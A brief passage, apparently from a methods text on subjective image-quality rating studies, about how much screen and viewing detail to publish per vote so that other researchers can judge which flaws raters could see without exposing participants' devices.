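Most of these values are easy to record during a study. However, detailed screen data can help identify a person's device, so a public dataset may have to give rounded values. Publishing the reduction factor and an approximate visual angle for each vote would reveal less about the device and still let other researchers estimate which flaws the rater could have seen.
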